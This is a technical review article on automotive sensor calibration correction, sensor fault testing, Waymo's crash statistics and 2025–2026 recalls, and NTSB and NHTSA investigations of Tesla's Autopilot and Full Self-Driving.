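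The mean position error was 9.5 cm per axis, but about 12.6 cm in two of the three directions. If the researchers spread the injected shifts evenly between −25 and +25 cm, the mean error with no correction would have been 12.5 cm. So the network apparently corrected the camera's height but did little to correct its position in the other two directions.

A mean also depends on how large the initial errors were. RLCNet's widest tests, like those of Luu and colleagues, include errors of up to ±10° on each of three axes. If the researchers drew these errors evenly from that range, only about one case in 8,000 would start with an error of half a degree or less on every axis. Most cars in service probably have errors that small most of the time. A corrector could therefore do very well in these tests and still make a typical car's calibration slightly worse.

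### When a correction makes the error worse

*Auditing Targetless Camera–LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (Ma and Yan, 2026) tested small errors separately and included cases with no error. Ma and Yan built their own correctors, so their results don't show that RLCNet or RC-AutoCalib would fail. But their tests would suit any system that rewrites its own calibration.

The simplest corrector uses edges. The side of a parked van, for example, should appear as an edge in the image and as a sudden jump in distance in the lidar data. The corrector selects the lidar points at such jumps and searches for the rotation and shift that place them closest to edges in the image.

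Ma and Yan ran the corrector on 27 recorded drives from Argoverse 2, a public dataset. They injected "mild" calibration errors of 0.5–2° and 2–10 cm, and "severe" ones of 5–10° and 20–35 cm. In the mild cases, the corrector increased the mean angular error from 1.25° to 6.24° and added 25 cm to the position error.

Leaves, shadows and road texture also create image edges that have nothing to do with distance. After the mild corrections, 53% of the lidar points lay within 3 pixels of an edge, compared with 46% under the true calibration. The corrector had improved the edge alignment it was measuring but made the calibration much worse, leaving the median point 147 pixels from its correct place.

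The wide search also allowed this, because the corrector could turn the camera by up to 13.7° on each axis. A 1° limit would have capped the damage but would also prevent the corrector from correcting for a hard knock.

Ma and Yan then tried combining 20 frames and replacing the ordinary edges with ones that a neural network had learned to recognise. The table shows the average change in error, where a plus sign means the correction increased the error. They tested the learned versions on only nine drives.

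| Corrector | Mild: angle | Mild: position | Severe: angle | Severe: position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges, one frame | +5.0° | +25 cm | No clear change | +13 cm |
| Edges, 20 frames | +2.6° | +33 cm | −2.5° | +18 cm |
| Learned edges, one frame | +3.5° | +33 cm | −2.2° | +19 cm |
| Learned edges, 20 frames | No clear change | +33 cm | −5.2° | No clear change |

No version clearly helped with mild errors. For severe errors, a developer who checked only the angle would have approved three of the four versions, although two of those three clearly made the position worse.

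A corrector must also leave a correct calibration unchanged. When Ma and Yan started the one-frame learned version from the true calibration, it moved the camera's angle by more than 0.5° in 99% of frames. This test is easy to run on any dataset with a known calibration, and a corrector that fails it would introduce errors in cars that need no correction.

An imperfect corrector could still be useful if its confidence scores ranked helpful corrections above harmful ones. Ma and Yan measured how well they did this using the AUC. For the simplest corrector, the AUC was 0.75 with mild and severe cases combined, above their target of 0.70. But it was only 0.51 among mild cases, hardly better than chance, and 0.65 among severe ones. The scores mostly distinguished large errors from small ones, so a developer who looked only at the combined figure would have overestimated how well they identified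 helpful corrections.

A better sign was whether the corrector reached the same answer from six different starting points. For the 20-frame edge version, this measure scored 0.81 in mild cases and 0.76 in severe ones. But a system also needs a cut-off that accepts some corrections while rejecting nearly all the harmful ones. Using 2,748 proposed corrections from 15 other drives, Ma and Yan found no cut-off that met their safety requirement, so their safeguard rejected every correction.

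Finally, the corrected values have to improve the task that uses them. Ma and Yan tested a program that estimates the car's path from camera and lidar data, on a further 15 drives with no error, mild errors and severe errors. The average path error was 4.5 m with the true calibration and 7.5 m with the injected errors left uncorrected, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. When the program accepted every correction, the average path error rose to 20.5 m, which is clearly worse than making no corrections.

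The program's internal check, which measures how closely points land where the estimated motion predicts, did not reveal this. The average discrepancy was 1.98 pixels with the true calibration, 1.97 with no corrections accepted, and 1.94 with every correction accepted, even though accepting every correction produced the worst path.

Automatic correction also complicates the claim that a car's code has not changed. The program may be identical to the validated one, but it now uses calibration values that it wrote itself and nobody has checked. The manufacturer therefore has to validate the corrector and the detection software together.

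### Faults that alignment tests leave out

Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults into five categories by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software inside the sensor, and combinations of these. They provide a toolkit of 94 routines that imitate these faults in recorded data, with 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Each routine has four levels of severity, and the toolkit labels every altered frame.

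The alignment tests above cover only part of the calibration category. They leave out ageing hardware, such as a laser that loses power and range or a radar amplifier that loses gain. A sensor can be perfectly aligned and still have either fault.

These studies also mostly assume that the sensors are synchronized. On a car turning at 20° per second, a delay of 25 milliseconds between camera and lidar looks like a 0.5° misalignment, which disappears when the car drives straight. If a correction system adjusted the camera's stored angle to compensate during the turn, that angle would be wrong once the road straightened. Cholakkal and colleagues assume correct timing, and Ma and Yan exclude timing errors from their tests.

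A program that compares only the camera and the lidar will also fail to detect movement that the two sensors share. If a knock twists a roof rack that carries both, they stay aligned with each other, but the car will misplace every object relative to its own direction of travel.

Combined faults may be harder still, because a corrector needs many lidar points to detect that a camera has turned, and an ageing lidar could therefore prevent it from detecting a loose camera. Possenti and colleagues compared nine earlier surveys and tools, and judged that three covered combined faults in part and none covered them fully. They were arguing for their own toolkit, but the gap is plausible because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of single faults.

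The toolkit alters data to imitate the symptoms of a sensor fault instead of damaging a real sensor. Its published examples are altered images and scans, so a developer would still have to run a detector on such data to measure how much detection worsens. The developer would also need to know which of the four severity levels corresponds to, say, an eight-year-old lidar, and that requires measurements from old sensors.

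## Robotaxi fleets: crash statistics and recalls after expansion

Altered recordings let researchers measure how a sensor fault affects detection, but not how often it leads to a crash. Robotaxi companies have better evidence about crashes, because their cars drive millions of miles on public roads and NHTSA requires them to report even minor collisions. But a fleet's record is hard to interpret, because in one year a company may open new cities, add freeways, release new software several times and buy newer cars, while the sensors on its older cars age.

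Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published crash rates far below those of human drivers, but it also filed at least five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. The recalls followed incidents in which its cars passed stopped school buses, drove into flood water, entered closed freeway lanes (two recalls) or failed to stay stopped for a police officer's hand signals. A recall is a manufacturer's formal correction of a safety defect, which Waymo can usually make by updating its software. Waymo has described all five as problems with how the software handles a situation, not with worn or misaligned sensors.

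### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's safety data page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
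|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These figures imply 3 crashes with serious injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 crashes with any injury instead of 1,024.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the distance people drive in each city. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Many minor crashes go unreported, and NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of crashes with injuries. Waymo corrects the any-injury benchmark for this, presumably by dividing it by 0.68. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for serious-injury or airbag-deployment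 crashes, so those comparisons may slightly understate the reductions.

In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury, based on the difference of 841 injury crashes. It says "at least" because it assumes only one injured person per crash. But the number of crashes is an estimate, and it would be about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes. The correction is reasonable, but the estimate depends on it too heavily for 841 to be a minimum.

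Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for location, which matters a great deal for a taxi service because its passengers determine where it drives. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the quiet half of a city and 6 in the busy half, and drive equally in both, so they average 4. If Waymo does three quarters of its driving in the busy half, the earlier exposure formula weights the human crash rates by Waymo's shares of distance and gives a fair benchmark of 5 (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6).

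Adjusting the benchmark for location doesn't adjust it for weather. If Waymo suspends service during a storm while other people keep driving, their crashes still count towards the benchmark unless someone removes them.

It is unclear whether Waymo's 271.3 million miles include freeway driving. The benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo presents the comparison as one for surface streets. But it defines the total as the miles it has driven without a human driver in the cities where it offers rides, which would include the freeway rides it opened to the public in November 2025. Including freeway miles would probably lower Waymo's crash rate slightly relative to the benchmark, because roads without junctions or pedestrians tend to have fewer crashes per mile. If the total excludes them, the comparison provides no evidence about freeways. The main tables divide the results by city and type of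 crash and don't give a separate freeway rate.

The 82% figure also may not apply to freeways, because almost half of the total reduction comes from injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and freeways have no ordinary intersections. Human drivers would have had 404 of these crashes, and Waymo had 15. The reduction in rear-end crashes is only 48%, from 169 to 88. Waymo's advantage on freeways could still be large.

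### Criticism of the figures

Waymo's average safety record has not worsened as the company has expanded. It reported 85% fewer serious injuries in a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports 92% fewer serious crashes up to December 2025, and Quartz (2026) reports 94% fewer for over 220 million miles up to March 2026.

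The rise from 92% to 95% is too small to mean much. With only three serious crashes in the record, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, even if the benchmark is exactly right. The totals are also cumulative, so millions of older miles would dilute any recent deterioration. An analyst would need to compare crash rates between newer and older miles in the same city, and between new and old cities, to find out whether expansion has made the service less safe.

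Some safety advocates told Hawkins that the data are incomplete. Quartz reports a narrower criticism from analysts, who point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped and that catastrophic crashes are rare.

Waymo has a good answer to the worry about missing crashes, because NHTSA requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag, whereas police miss many crashes between human drivers. Waymo also publishes the identification numbers of the reports it counts, so other researchers can repeat the analysis. It concedes that its comparison with human drivers is not perfectly like-for-like.

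Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that were not hit. This makes the comparison consistent, but if a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided with each other, the crash would not count against Waymo.

None of this addresses the analysts' criticism about mapped urban roads, because even a complete and fair comparison on the roads in the record can provide little evidence about safety on a new kind of road.

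### What a few million miles can establish

Atlanta has the shortest record of the five cities. Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious-injury crash, which its page lists as a 100% reduction. At Atlanta's human benchmark of 0.22 such crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have 8.6 × 0.22 = 1.9 over the same distance. If crashes are independent, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time (e⁻¹·⁹ ≈ 0.15). By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 3/8.6 = 0.35 per million miles, or 1.6 times the human rate.

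It would take even longer to notice that the fleet had become much worse than its own average. Waymo's overall rate is 3 serious crashes in 271 million miles, or 0.011 per million. The table shows how often a fleet would have no serious crashes in a new city if it were either as dangerous as Atlanta's human drivers or ten times as dangerous as Waymo's average.

| Miles in the new city | Chance of no serious crash at the human rate | Chance of no serious crash at ten times Waymo's average |
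|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 52% | 72% |
| 8.6 million | 15% | 39% |
| 20 million | 1% | 11% |

Even if moving to a new city made Waymo ten times as dangerous, it would probably drive its first 3 million miles there without a serious crash.

Less severe crashes are more useful at this stage. Human drivers would have had about 56 crashes with any injury over the same distance in Atlanta, and Waymo had 7. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, so Waymo is very likely safer than human drivers there by this measure. Whether it also has fewer serious-injury crashes depends on how often its injury crashes are serious. That proportion may be similar in two cities with similar streets, but not on a freeway, where a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it has at 25 mph.

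Suppose a company had driven 5 million miles on freeways, and that human drivers there had serious crashes at half Atlanta's rate. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would be expected to have 0.55 serious crashes over that distance, and would have none 58% of the time. A record of no serious crashes would be even weaker evidence of safety around roadworks, which would make up only a small share of those miles.

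A crash count without mileage is even weaker evidence. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Someone who knew only the count could wrongly conclude that the cars were crashing more often per mile. Comparisons between two companies, or between one company's crashes in two cities, also need mileage, because a count of 20 against 5 could mean only that one fleet drove four times as far.

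A single crash doesn't by itself show that expansion has made a fleet more dangerous. In January 2026, a Waymo that had been travelling at about 17 mph struck a nine-year-old girl outside a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, according to *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on the news aggregator HeadTopics. Waymo had 7 crashes with injured pedestrians in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had 93. It drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so it could expect two or three such crashes even if its crash rate hadn't risen. Investigators still have good reason to examine the Santa Monica crash in detail, since it could reveal a fault in how the cars drive near schools.

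### School buses and a software change

In 2025, Waymo's cars began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. School authorities recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Austin and Atlanta have the fewest miles of the cities in Waymo's comparison, so expansion is an obvious possible cause.

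Waymo gave a different explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. Then a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then moved the car forward while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

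The feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed, so testing the new prediction method alone might have missed the fault, even if the predictions were more accurate on average.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and identified the first known case on 22 September. It linked the fault to 12 citations but no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and decided on a formal recall in December.

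Waymo's engineers found a specific mechanism by which the new software caused the behaviour, so this failure did not arise "without any code change". The cars probably also met more school buses around the time of the wide deployment, because the school year had begun a few weeks earlier, and expansion may have added to the number. But the mechanism is better evidence of the cause than the timing.

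The correction may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

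Some of the later incidents may also have had another cause. In January 2026, according to HeadTopics, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus and then drove on after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Better prediction software would not prevent that mistake. Cars could therefore keep passing school buses even after a recall fixes the defect it describes.

### A flooded road and a power cut

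On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into flood water on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio. Waymo wrote in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), that the car had detected water that might be too deep to cross and had slowed but not stopped.

The sensors and detection software had therefore provided enough information to identify the danger. The fault was in how the system responded, and Waymo said it could occur on any higher-speed road.

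The recall covered 3,791 cars with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system, including every software version before the company changed its operating rules that day. This suggests a general weakness, because a fault introduced by one software release would normally lead to a recall of only that release, as in the school bus recall.

Expansion probably exposed an existing weakness. San Antonio is not among the five cities in Waymo's crash comparison, and a fleet that expands to more places with heavy storms will encounter deep water more often. But Phoenix also has flash floods, so the same thing could have happened in a city where Waymo had driven for years.

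A fleet can also fail in a familiar city when conditions there change. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at traffic lights that had gone dark. HeadTopics reports that workers had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand, and that the stalled cars held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo had not enlarged its service area, but the power cut changed conditions within it for many cars at once.

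### Roadworks on freeways

The freeway recalls are the clearest case of failure after a planned expansion. Waymo described the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 April 2026, about five months after freeway rides opened to the public, a car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks. On 19 April, five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars better recognise and respond to closures.

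On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a car carrying a couple sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it.

Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second error can occur because a driving system often has to choose between imperfect paths. As a simplified example, suppose the software gives a path 100 penalty points for passing close to a stopped vehicle and 20 for crossing a line of cones. If a vehicle stops ahead, crossing the cones has the lower penalty, so the car enters the closed lane. That may be sensible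 on a city street at 20 mph, but on a freeway the car may enter the lane at full speed when workers and heavy equipment are in it.

Waymo's wording does not make clear how many of the 13 incidents had each cause. The causes need different remedies, because better recognition of cones would not help a car that had recognised them and crossed them anyway. Waymo improved the software's recognition of roadworks and raised their priority over other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a work zone, and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one.

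The 13 incidents happened on only three days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so these are closer to three independent failures than 13. This undermines the usual statistics, which treat each mile as a separate trial. A fleet can drive for months without an incident and then have seven in one day because a road crew arranged its cones in a way the software handles badly.

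The recall covered all 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver, so the number doesn't measure how often the fault occurred. Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

The problem then came back. From 1 October, 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes, three of them on 9 November, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped freeway service in the rest of the country and filed another recall, which covered 4,488 cars according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

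The June software did not eliminate the problem, but without the freeway mileage, the incident counts cannot show whether it reduced the rate per freeway mile. The cars had 13 known incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. By the second period the fleet had grown by about 16%, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the first. If the cars drove five times as far on freeways in the autumn, the rate fell by more than 80%. If they drove the same distance, it hardly changed.

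Expanding onto freeways made the failure possible and exposed a weakness in the software. A car that never uses freeways can't enter a closed freeway lane, and Waymo's June recall excluded cars that couldn't drive on freeways without a human. The code may also have changed after the first freeway ride. Waymo updates its cars regularly, and a release in early 2026 could have made the behaviour more likely. The software had certainly changed by the autumn, because the June update altered the functions that failed.

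Waymo's other November recall has a weaker link to expansion. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software apparently did not retain the instruction once the officer was hidden. Police direct traffic in every city, so a growing fleet would probably have met this situation even without entering any new kind of road. Waymo finished updating the cars on 6 November.

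### Narrowing the domain as a remedy

On the day of the flood in San Antonio, Waymo narrowed its cars' "approved scope of operation" to exclude more of the times and places where a fast road might flood. It did this through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps, which NHTSA's recall report describes as an interim remedy while Waymo develops a final one.

Narrowing the domain is faster than rewriting the software because it can take effect within hours. It also avoids introducing new driving behaviour that could fail unexpectedly, which matters because the school-bus fault came from a software change.

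But Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after it narrowed their limits, and in May it paused service in Georgia and Texas for that reason, CBS News reports. Similarly, on freeways, the three entries into closed lanes on 9 November came three days after Waymo had updated its approved scope to reduce that risk, according to Infobae.

Such a limit works only if the company or the car can detect when it applies. Waymo can check weather forecasts, but rain may fall harder than forecast or collect under one bridge. It can also get a list of planned freeway closures, but a crew may start early, or a crash may force the police to close a lane without notice. The car must then recognise the closure itself, which it had failed to do. ODD monitoring, as Shakeri describes it, has the same weakness.

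The most reliable limits are ones that a car can obey without the ability it lacks. A car needs only a map to avoid all freeways, but to avoid just those with closed lanes, it needs accurate information about every closure that night. California's ban covers all freeways, including many miles that the cars could have driven safely.

The ban followed two incidents in particular. According to the Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, three cars entered roadworks on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. (The 5 November entries may be separate from the three of 9 November, or one of the dates may be wrong.) The DMV says the restriction will stay until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the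 wheel, so it can gather evidence about roadworks without relying on the software alone.

Narrowing the domain also lowers a company's crash rate without improving its driving. Suppose storms account for 1% of a fleet's miles and 10% of its crashes. If the company stops driving in storms, its crash rate falls by about 9% with the same software. Passengers are safer because a Waymo won't drive them into a flood, but some of them will make the trip with a human driver instead, and any crash they have will count towards the human benchmark.

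### How a low crash rate and a serious fault can coexist

Waymo's record of injury crashes is strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they have driven most. The recalls don't contradict this, partly because most of the incidents behind them were not crashes and therefore count as safe miles in the crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault, and no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed freeway lanes in the autumn.

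Even a fatal crash might barely have changed the average. If one of the 13 cars that entered roadworks in the spring had killed a worker, and Waymo had counted the crash in its comparison, its total of serious crashes would have been 4 instead of 3, against about 58 for human drivers. The reduction relative to human drivers would have been 93% instead of 95%.

An average over all road users is the wrong measure for road workers, because they work in closed freeway lanes, where this fault matters and most other people rarely stand. Waymo's cars could reduce total injuries and still increase the risk to road workers. Whether they did depends on how often human drivers enter the same closures, which some certainly do. When Waymo's safety board considered the school-bus recall, it looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped buses. A similar figure for closed freeway lanes would make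 the 24 known entries in 2026 much easier to judge.

A Waymo spokesperson quoted by Engadget called the November recalls standard steps in validating the technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments". This is partly right, because nobody can list every arrangement of cones in advance, and staged deployment, as Bishop and colleagues propose, depends on learning from a limited amount of real driving. Waymo also corrected its whole fleet within two weeks in June, which is impossible with human drivers. But the argument holds only if each stage is small enough to limit the harm from an undiscovered fault. By the autumn, Waymo offered freeway rides in five regions, and many of its cars could encounter the same closure on the same night.

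An assessor judging whether the freeway software is ready would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly, as well as how many they entered. Eleven entries in 20 encounters would be unacceptable, whereas 11 in 100,000 might be better than human drivers manage. Even a very large number of miles on open freeway can't distinguish between these two cases.

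## Crash investigations of driver assistance beyond its limits

Drivers usually decide where to switch on a driver-assistance system, so its maker has less control over where it is used than a robotaxi company, which can pull its whole fleet off the freeways overnight. In two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, drivers were using Tesla's Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Autopilot combines cruise control that follows the car in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane.

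The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated both crashes. It determines probable causes and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall, a power that belongs to NHTSA.

### Two trucks crossing the road

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, a Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph on a four-lane highway when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway to cross another four-lane highway, and a Model 3 went under its trailer at 69 mph. That driver also died, and neither driver had braked.

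Both roads had a median, but also side roads and driveways. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports 34 of these in the five miles around the Delray Beach crash. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot was for limited-access highways, which traffic can enter and leave only by ramps, and for areas with no cross traffic.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the car in Williston already used map data to classify roads, but its software let a driver switch on Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough. The classification affected the car's speed. The two-lane road at the start of the trip was "non-preferred", so Autopilot allowed at most 5 mph above the speed limit there. The highway where the driver died was "preferred", so Autopilot would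 have allowed up to 90 mph.

One Board member, Christopher Hart, added that the manual's wording was ambiguous. The manual restricted Autosteer to "highways and limited-access roads", and the road in Williston is arguably a highway. He also doubted that many owners read the manual.

### What the sensors did

The car's records from the Williston crash contain no sign that the system detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Neither Tesla nor its competitors had designed automatic emergency braking for crossing traffic. When NHTSA tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track, neither responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path, although the Tesla avoided most rear-end crashes.

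Tesla told the NTSB that in the Delray Beach crash, the camera system did not consistently detect and track the truck, and its detections never matched the radar data. Emergency braking required both sensors to agree, so it didn't activate.

In these crashes, the road differed from the conditions the software was designed for. On a limited-access highway, the same software would have had no crossing trucks to detect. Neither report mentions a worn or misaligned sensor, and the driver in Delray Beach had owned his car for only about three months. Neither report attributes the crash to a software update either, so these crashes closely fit the phrase "without any code change."

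For both crashes, the Board's statement of probable cause begins with the truck driver's failure to yield, followed by the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. But an unexpected truck is a normal hazard on a road with driveways, and a system designed for such roads would have to allow for it.

### Better warnings or a restriction on use

Autopilot relied on the driver to notice what it missed. It estimated the driver's attention by measuring small forces on the steering wheel and displayed a warning if it detected none for long enough.

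| | Williston | Delray Beach |
|---|---|---|
| Autosteer last switched on | 6.2 minutes before the crash | 9.9 seconds before the crash |
| Time without hands before the first warning, at that speed | 1–5 minutes | About 25 seconds |

The driver in Williston had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the system had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. The road gave a clear view for 345 m. Under the braking assumed earlier, a driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond could have stopped from 74 mph in about 141 m. The truck may not have been in his lane throughout his approach, but the NTSB concluded that either driver could have prevented the crash.

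After Williston, Tesla shortened the warning times and began temporarily disabling Autosteer for drivers who needed repeated warnings. These changes would probably have interrupted the first driver's long periods without hands on the wheel. They could not have helped the second driver, because the system had gone only 7.7 seconds without detecting his hands. Even the European rule described by the NTSB, which requires a warning after 15 seconds, would have been too slow. The second driver's wife told investigators that he had been vigilant when he used Autopilot with her in the car, so a brief lapse may have been enough to cause the crash.

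A restriction based on the map would have kept both drivers from switching on Autopilot on the roads where they crashed. After Williston, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit their systems to the conditions for which they had designed them. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that they did. The Board reasoned in part that people are poor at monitoring automation, so a design that depends on constant vigilance will sometimes fail.

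NHTSA declined, saying it had no current plans for such a check and would act if it found a defect. It had already investigated the Williston crash, and closed that investigation in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) after finding no defect and no case in which the systems had failed to perform as designed. The two agencies agreed on most of the facts but differed on what to ask of the design. Emergency braking that was not designed to detect crossing trucks still performs as designed when it ignores them. The Board thought the design should have kept the driver assistance system off roads where this limitation mattered.

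Tesla did not officially answer the Board's recommendation, though the other five carmakers did. The NTSB again listed the ODD among the safety issues in its investigation of a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California. During that investigation, Tesla argued that ODD limits don't apply to systems like Autopilot "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive.

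Tesla's position is weak as a reading of SAE's standard, which defines an ODD for driver assistance as well as for full automation. It is more reasonable as a view of responsibility, because a driver can see a side road and may benefit from help with steering even where there is cross traffic. Banning the system on such roads would remove any benefit along with the risk. But Tesla's position depends on the driver staying attentive, which the driver in Florida had not done, and Tesla's own manual had advised against using the system there.

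### The 2023 recall and later crashes

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million vehicles because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update made warnings more prominent and added checks on drivers, including when they used Autosteer away from limited-access highways. The update didn't confine Autosteer to those highways, so it fell short of what the Board had requested six years earlier. In April 2024, after further crashes, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate.

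On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). Investigators had not confirmed that the system was on. Even if it was, the crash is poor evidence about the 2023 recall, which concerned Autosteer, a different system. A rule limiting use to freeways would not have prevented the crash, because it happened on a freeway. The unusual condition was the closure, as in Waymo's freeway recalls.

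### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. It steers, brakes and makes turns on city streets as well as highways, while the driver remains responsible. Because FSD works on many kinds of road, its limits depend more on what its cameras can see than on where the car is.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. The investigation began with four crashes, including one in which a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a step that Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says typically precedes a recall.

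NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the investigation covered nine crashes and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. The new figure includes two more model years, so the increase doesn't mean that the problem had spread. The nine crashes caused one death and one reported injury, and NHTSA planned to examine six more recent incidents.

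The investigation centres on degradation detection, a function that is supposed to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver early enough to take over. This is a different task from detecting a car or a pedestrian. In thick fog, the camera image may contain no trace of a stopped car, so the software has to react to the fog itself before the car comes into view.

A useful warning also has to come several seconds before a possible impact. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 114 m to stop, a distance the car covers in just under four seconds at that speed. If the warning comes one second before impact, that driver won't have touched the brake. A driver looking at a phone will need longer.

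In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until "immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed, though an earlier warning might affect a crash without preventing it. The analysis also implies that the update would probably have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

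If the software warns at the first sign of haze, drivers will see so many alerts that they may start to ignore them, but a warning delayed until the problem is certain may be useless. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Drivers may have found the original alert annoying, but a silent yellow message is easier to miss, especially for someone relying on the car to monitor the road. NHTSA has asked Tesla what studies supported the change.

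### The removal of radar

Glare, fog and dust are temporary conditions, not sensor drift. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions the car cannot clear itself. The agency notes in its letter that wipers may deal with general rain and headlights may deal with darkness.

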